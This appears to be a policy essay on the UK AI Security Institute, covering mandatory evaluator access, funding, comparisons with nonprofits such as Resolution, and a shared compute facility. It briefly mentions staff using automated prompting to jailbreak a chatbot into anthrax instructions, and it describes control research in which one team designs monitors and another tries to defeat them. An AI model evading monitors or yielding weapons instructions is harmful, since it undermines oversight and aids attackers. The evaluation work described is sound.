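There is no good public evidence that AISI has softened a finding to please a developer, although softening would be hard to detect. AISI could make it easier to detect by publishing a list of every evaluation it finishes, with the dates of access, whether the results are public, and who asked for any delay or redaction. Even if AISI left out sensitive details, readers would still learn how often it kept unfavourable results private.

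### A legal right of access

Such a list would expose pressure from a company, but the company could still refuse access to its next model. To prevent that, an institute needs a legal right to access. In September, the American advocacy group ARI (2026) published a letter to the US Senate from a coalition of organisations. The coalition argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory independent audits of AI models.

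On 30 November Amodei also called for a law, proposing compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outside testers and a requirement that companies admit embedded evaluators. He wants the government to be able to halt the training or use of a model in some circumstances. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026)). Congress had passed no such law by then, eleven weeks after his first proposals, though The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely.

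The main objection to requiring companies to give access is that it could end informal cooperation. AISI's sabotage study benefited from an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.5 and from working with Anthropic. An engineer may happily tell a researcher that a model behaved oddly last week. If the researcher's institute can use that remark to block a release, the company's lawyers will want to approve every conversation. The institute could then have guaranteed access to the model but learn less about where to look for problems.

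This is a serious drawback, but the OpenAI pilots suggest that voluntary access is already becoming formal. They have approved lists of employees, procedures for confirming what those employees say, and a process for disputes. Companies would also still have reasons to cooperate under a law, since they want outsiders to find dangerous faults before customers or attackers do. And informal cooperation helps an institute only as long as the company chooses to continue it.

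A narrow law would probably preserve more of the cooperation than a broad one. It could guarantee a few basics, such as access to the model and its reasoning traces for 20 working days before release, and leave anything further to agreement. Companies could ask for redactions to protect security or trade secrets, but an independent person would settle disputes. Legislators could also give a separate regulator the power to block a release, so AISI remained a research body. Developers would know that AISI still had to report an immediate danger, so the separation could reduce their caution but not remove it.

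David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, uses "capture" in a different sense. He objects that Amodei's rules would be regulatory capture by the large companies, because they can afford the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups cannot. This is a fair criticism of a rule that covered every small custom model. It is much weaker against a right of access limited to the few developers training the most capable models, though such a limit would leave out smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

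Britain's latest measures do not include a legal right of this kind. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Burnham also wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027 that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. Such an agreement could eventually help with the problem of home-government permission, but only if the United States joined it, and Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

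A British law would not solve that problem by itself. Parliament could require a company to let AISI test a model before selling it in Britain, and a company that wanted British customers would have a strong reason to comply. That reason would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which was available only in the United States. If the US government forbade a company to share such a model, the company would almost certainly obey. To get access to those models, AISI would need an agreement with the US government that let allied institutes test alongside American ones, as AISI and its American counterpart did in 2024.

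## Government institutes compared with universities and nonprofits

Premise 5 is that public support leads outside researchers to findings the companies would not have produced. Even if that is true, government may not deserve the credit. A nonprofit with the same people and money might have found the same things, in which case a philanthropist could fund the research as well as a minister could. Irving makes this distinction in *Reflections on AISI*, where he writes that AISI's work is sometimes good because it happens inside the UK government, and sometimes because AISI is an independent research organisation full of talented people.

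### Money and staff

The AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year, employs over 100 technical staff, and has priority access to national computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. Journalists often quote larger totals that seem to cover several years. Mint's *AI oversight* mentions £240 million granted in 2025, over three and a half years of funding at the current rate. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts the government's backing at £360 million. These figures probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the budget.

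AISI will soon have more funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the Budget included the money. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover, but if it were spread over three, it would raise AISI's annual funding by about 60%.

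Other public institutes have much less money than AISI, which Mint describes as the best-funded agency in the world for testing advanced models. CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of AISI's budget. Canada's institute started in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Australia, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies.

| Organisation | Funding | Approximate value in pounds | Main work |
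|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million a year | £66 million a year | Testing and research on many risks |
| CAISI | $10 million in 2026 | £7.5 million a year | Testing and standards |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years | £5 million a year | Research and testing |
| Alignment Project | £27 million for one round of grants | £27 million in total | Alignment and control research |
| Resolution | Up to $160 million | £120 million in total | Alignment research |

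AISI's published budget does not separate alignment from testing, but the Alignment Project gives some idea of its spending on alignment grants. Excluding OpenAI's £5.6 million, the fund has £21 million, or £16 million if Amazon's £5 million of computing credits are also excluded. If AISI had paid the full amount over two years, alignment grants would have taken 12% to 16% of its budget. The true share must be lower, because philanthropists, other companies and other public bodies also contributed.

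AISI also pays its own alignment researchers, but alignment is only one of its at least seven research areas, so most of its budget probably goes to testing and other safety research. CAISI is best known for testing, and its budget of $10 million a year leaves little money for other work.

### What depends on being public

Advising ministers is the part of AISI's work that depends most on its place in government. In August 2025 Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's AI adviser. She was to divide her time between AISI and Downing Street and report directly to the prime minister, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). A year later she became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*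 (2026). Officials also sought Irving's advice within days of his arrival, asking him to help get the technical details right in the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made around an international summit in May 2024.

AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave Burnham the November warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day: AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them (The Straits Times). He also had the letter published and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. A nonprofit could have reached the same conclusion, but a prime minister would have been much less likely to quote it to Parliament.

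Work that depends on classified knowledge also requires a public body, although such knowledge matters more for studying misuse than for alignment. AISI's staff showed a reporter how they could get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax by using a program that sent it thousands of prompts. Anyone with enough skill could look for such a weakness, but judging how much the answer would help a real attacker may take knowledge that only security agencies have. Researchers who study reward hacking or debate rarely need such knowledge.

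A government institute can also bring countries together. Companies and nonprofits can write technical standards, but they cannot negotiate for a country. The Prime Minister's Office has offered AISI's expertise to other governments and asked it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

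Government institutes have an uncertain advantage in model access. In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Being part of a government probably helped, since governments have to defend their own systems against attacks that such a model might enable. But METR and Apollo Research, which are outside government, have also tested unreleased models. AISI's nationality also became a disadvantage in September, when the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold models from British testers.

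AISI's testing software, Inspect, owes less to government, since a nonprofit could have written it. Anyone can use it for free, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators already do. Sharing the software saves new testing groups from building their own and makes it easier to repeat another group's tests. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the industry standard, which they think would take sustained government support.

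Published research mostly depends on good staff outside the companies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published a large study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people, which a university could have run with enough money. AISI's early work on control is more relevant to premise 5. When that work began, according to Irving, no developer had control measures in place. AISI's researchers had to simulate them, with one team designing defences and another trying to beat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors that review what their models do.

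AISI was therefore working on a problem before the companies had deployed any defence. This somewhat supports premise 5, though it does not show that AISI's research led to the monitors. It is even weaker evidence that the work had to happen in government, because Redwood Research, a nonprofit, also works on control.

The same is true of most of AISI's alignment research. Its sabotage tests needed privileged access to some models, but a trusted nonprofit with the same access could have run them. Government mainly adds a way for the results to reach people who can act on them.

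### The departure to Resolution

In 2026 AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and several of its alignment researchers left for a new nonprofit. Irving had decided in December 2023 to move from DeepMind to government. He writes that AISI was his favourite job to date and that he left for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area. He publicly invited experienced researchers to apply for his old job.

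The new organisation, first called Sequent and then Resolution, brought together people from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a research group known for applying singular learning theory to alignment. This mathematical theory describes models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Researchers use it to study which settings training will favour and when a model will move from one kind of solution to another. Timaeus's head of research, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on it.

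The founders think the two groups' work fits together. For example, a proof that two models debating each other do best by telling the truth would be of little use if ordinary training never led models to that strategy, and a theory of learning might show whether it does. Resolution also expects learning theory to identify the stages of training where a change would have the most effect, and methods such as debate to show what change to make.

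Irving may have moved for family reasons, but those do not explain why others went with him or why they built a large organisation. The founders' main argument is speed. They think superintelligent AI may arrive within a few years, which would give groups that exchange ideas every six months too few chances to build on one another's work. They also want engineers to automate much of the research, which is hard for a small nonprofit to afford. They decided against joining a company partly to be free to publicise bad news.

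None of these reasons is a complaint about working in government. Irving writes that friction at AISI had in many ways decreased, because officials who produce results in an unusual way tend to get more freedom afterwards. He also thinks government had recently become a better place to work on AI.

Resolution initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far, awarded it $160 million, of which $108 million is guaranteed. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the organisation needs. That part alone is larger than the whole Alignment Project. The full grant is worth about £120 million, the same as the increase AISI received in the Budget. But AISI has to spread its increase over testing, research and standards, while Resolution can put nearly everything into alignment.

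It also got the money quickly. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation, while the Alignment Project took more than six months from its launch to announce its winners. The comparison is a little unfair, because AISI ran an open competition and Coefficient Giving was dealing with one well-known team. A public body would find it hard to justify giving £120 million to a single new organisation without a competition.

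Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. At 80 people, the full grant comes to $2 million per person, which can cover much more than salaries. Resolution intends to buy a lot of model use for automated reasoning, along with GPUs for small and medium experiments, but it does not plan any large training runs. It will pay well above the norm for universities and nonprofits, although it cannot match the equity that frontier developers offer.

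AISI kept its testing teams, its agreements with developers, its role in advising ministers and the 60 grants it had already awarded. These mostly depend on its being a government body. The people who left wanted to work on theory and small experiments, which don't require confidential information or access to ministers. This supports Irving's distinction, though it is only one case and he had a personal reason for his own move.

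Public alignment funding still has a role after the departure because it supports different work. Resolution is hiring experienced people for one organisation, while the Alignment Project supports 60 teams across many disciplines. AISI also helped make Resolution possible. Resolution's founders cite the earlier collaboration between AISI's alignment team and Timaeus as a main reason for joining forces.

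Resolution is too new to have results to set beside the Alignment Project's, so any comparison is still between budgets and plans.

### The limits of a government institute

AISI has hired well even though it cannot match company salaries, and Mint reports that many AISI staff took a pay cut to join. Keeping senior researchers may be a bigger problem than hiring them, now that a nonprofit can offer both a public mission and higher pay. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee noted that AISI relies on access to talent and on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

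Ministers can also change what AISI studies. When the government set it up in 2023, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed subjects ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and closer ties with defence scientists. AISI would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

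Kyle insisted that AISI's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with dropping bias from its remit. He was right about alignment, at least in the short run, since AISI launched the Alignment Project five months later. But bias researchers have good reason to doubt that a government institute is a secure place for long-term work. Another minister could drop alignment too, because AISI is a directorate of its department and has no separate legal status to protect its agenda.

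The national interest can conflict with independent research in less obvious ways. When the government announced AISI's new name, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. In 2026 the Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give a new government biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, about three times AISI's annual budget. There is no evidence that either deal influenced AISI's findings, but the government was asking for help from companies whose models AISI was testing.

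AISI's staff are also less free to speak than people at most nonprofits. Mint reports that they work under strict non-disclosure agreements, though they voice concerns about new systems in private. Some secrecy is unavoidable in work that involves unreleased models and weapons, but it means the public does not always hear AISI's views, even though AISI is independent of the companies.

The Commons committee recommended a separate regulator with power to pause dangerous training or block a release. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks society should accept. This would spare AISI's scientists from enforcing the rules, but it would not address pay or ministers' control of the agenda.

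### The limits of nonprofits and universities

Nonprofits can set their own agenda only as long as somebody will pay for it. Coefficient Giving provides all of Resolution's funding and also supports other groups, such as Geodesic Research. If it lost interest in theory, or came to share the companies' view of which methods are promising, several supposedly independent groups would be in trouble at once. Resolution wants to raise money from more sources once it has results.

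Some of that money may come from the AI companies' success. Resolution expects that the OpenAI Foundation, and people who become rich when Anthropic goes public, could soon add enormous sums to AI safety philanthropy. Donors whose wealth depends on a developer's value might be willing to fund critical research. But the researchers would face a milder version of company employees' conflict of interest, which would make public money more valuable as an alternative.

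Nonprofits also have a weaker claim to see unreleased models. Resolution expects developers may refuse to share their best models with groups that lack strong security, and may be unable to share them if a government has a say. Secure computers and specialist staff cost almost as much for a small group as for a large one. If good security cost $2 million a year, for example, a group of five would pay $400,000 per person and a group of 80 would pay $25,000. This favours a few large nonprofits over many small ones, although people in the field want a variety of approaches.

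Universities have less compute than AI companies or government institutes, and they hire slowly. Slow hiring matters little for work on a proof, but it matters a lot for a study of a model that its developer may replace within months.

Tenure is universities' main advantage. A tenured professor can spend ten years on an unfashionable problem and can criticise a company without risking a salary. Government researchers and most nonprofit staff do not have that security. But tenure does not provide colleagues, engineers or GPUs, and Murfet gave it up to work on alignment in a specialist group.

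Universities also train researchers whom the other organisations later hire. Resolution does not currently plan to take on people who need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that hiring experienced researchers away from other groups will leave fewer opportunities for beginners. They acknowledge that the field already has too few experienced people to spend its money well. Paying a nonprofit to hire a professor may speed up research this year but reduce the number of new researchers in five years. Public grants for doctoral students and postdocs would address that shortage directly, but few philanthropists who expect superintelligence within a few years are likely to prioritise them.

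### A shared research facility

Some researchers want to give universities and nonprofits a large facility of their own. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, calls for a "research commons" with frontier-scale compute, the best available models and staff to support them. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he says he wants governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for it together. He argues that fields such as medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, whereas a handful of companies now decide who can work on the strongest AI systems.

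He does not give a total cost, but he puts the full cost of training one new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per GPU. At that price, a facility with 100,000 GPUs would cost roughly £4.1 billion before electricity and staff, which is more than 60 years of AISI's current budget. For comparison, an American federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full National AI Research Resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

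The case for spending so much is that a facility that trained its own models could give outside researchers full access to them. They could study the training data, compare checkpoints and repeat a full-scale reinforcement-learning run without asking a developer's permission. Researchers can seldom do all of this with open-weight models.

But even Konwinski accepts that a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, so its models would probably lag behind theirs. A fault in Claude or GPT might not appear in the commons' models. A project that competed with the best models could also speed up AI development, and publishing its weights would give them to attackers as well as researchers. Konwinski takes the risk of misuse seriously but thinks concentrating control in a few companies is dangerous too.

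A smaller facility looks like better value for alignment research. About 10,000 GPUs would cost roughly £410 million at Isambard-AI's price, less than the £500 million Sovereign AI fund. That is too few GPUs to compete with a frontier developer, but many groups could retrain large open-weight models and test whether published alignment methods still work on them, if the government reserved the time for this. Resolution has decided to avoid large training runs, which suggests that some of the best-funded outsiders do not need a facility on Konwinski's scale.
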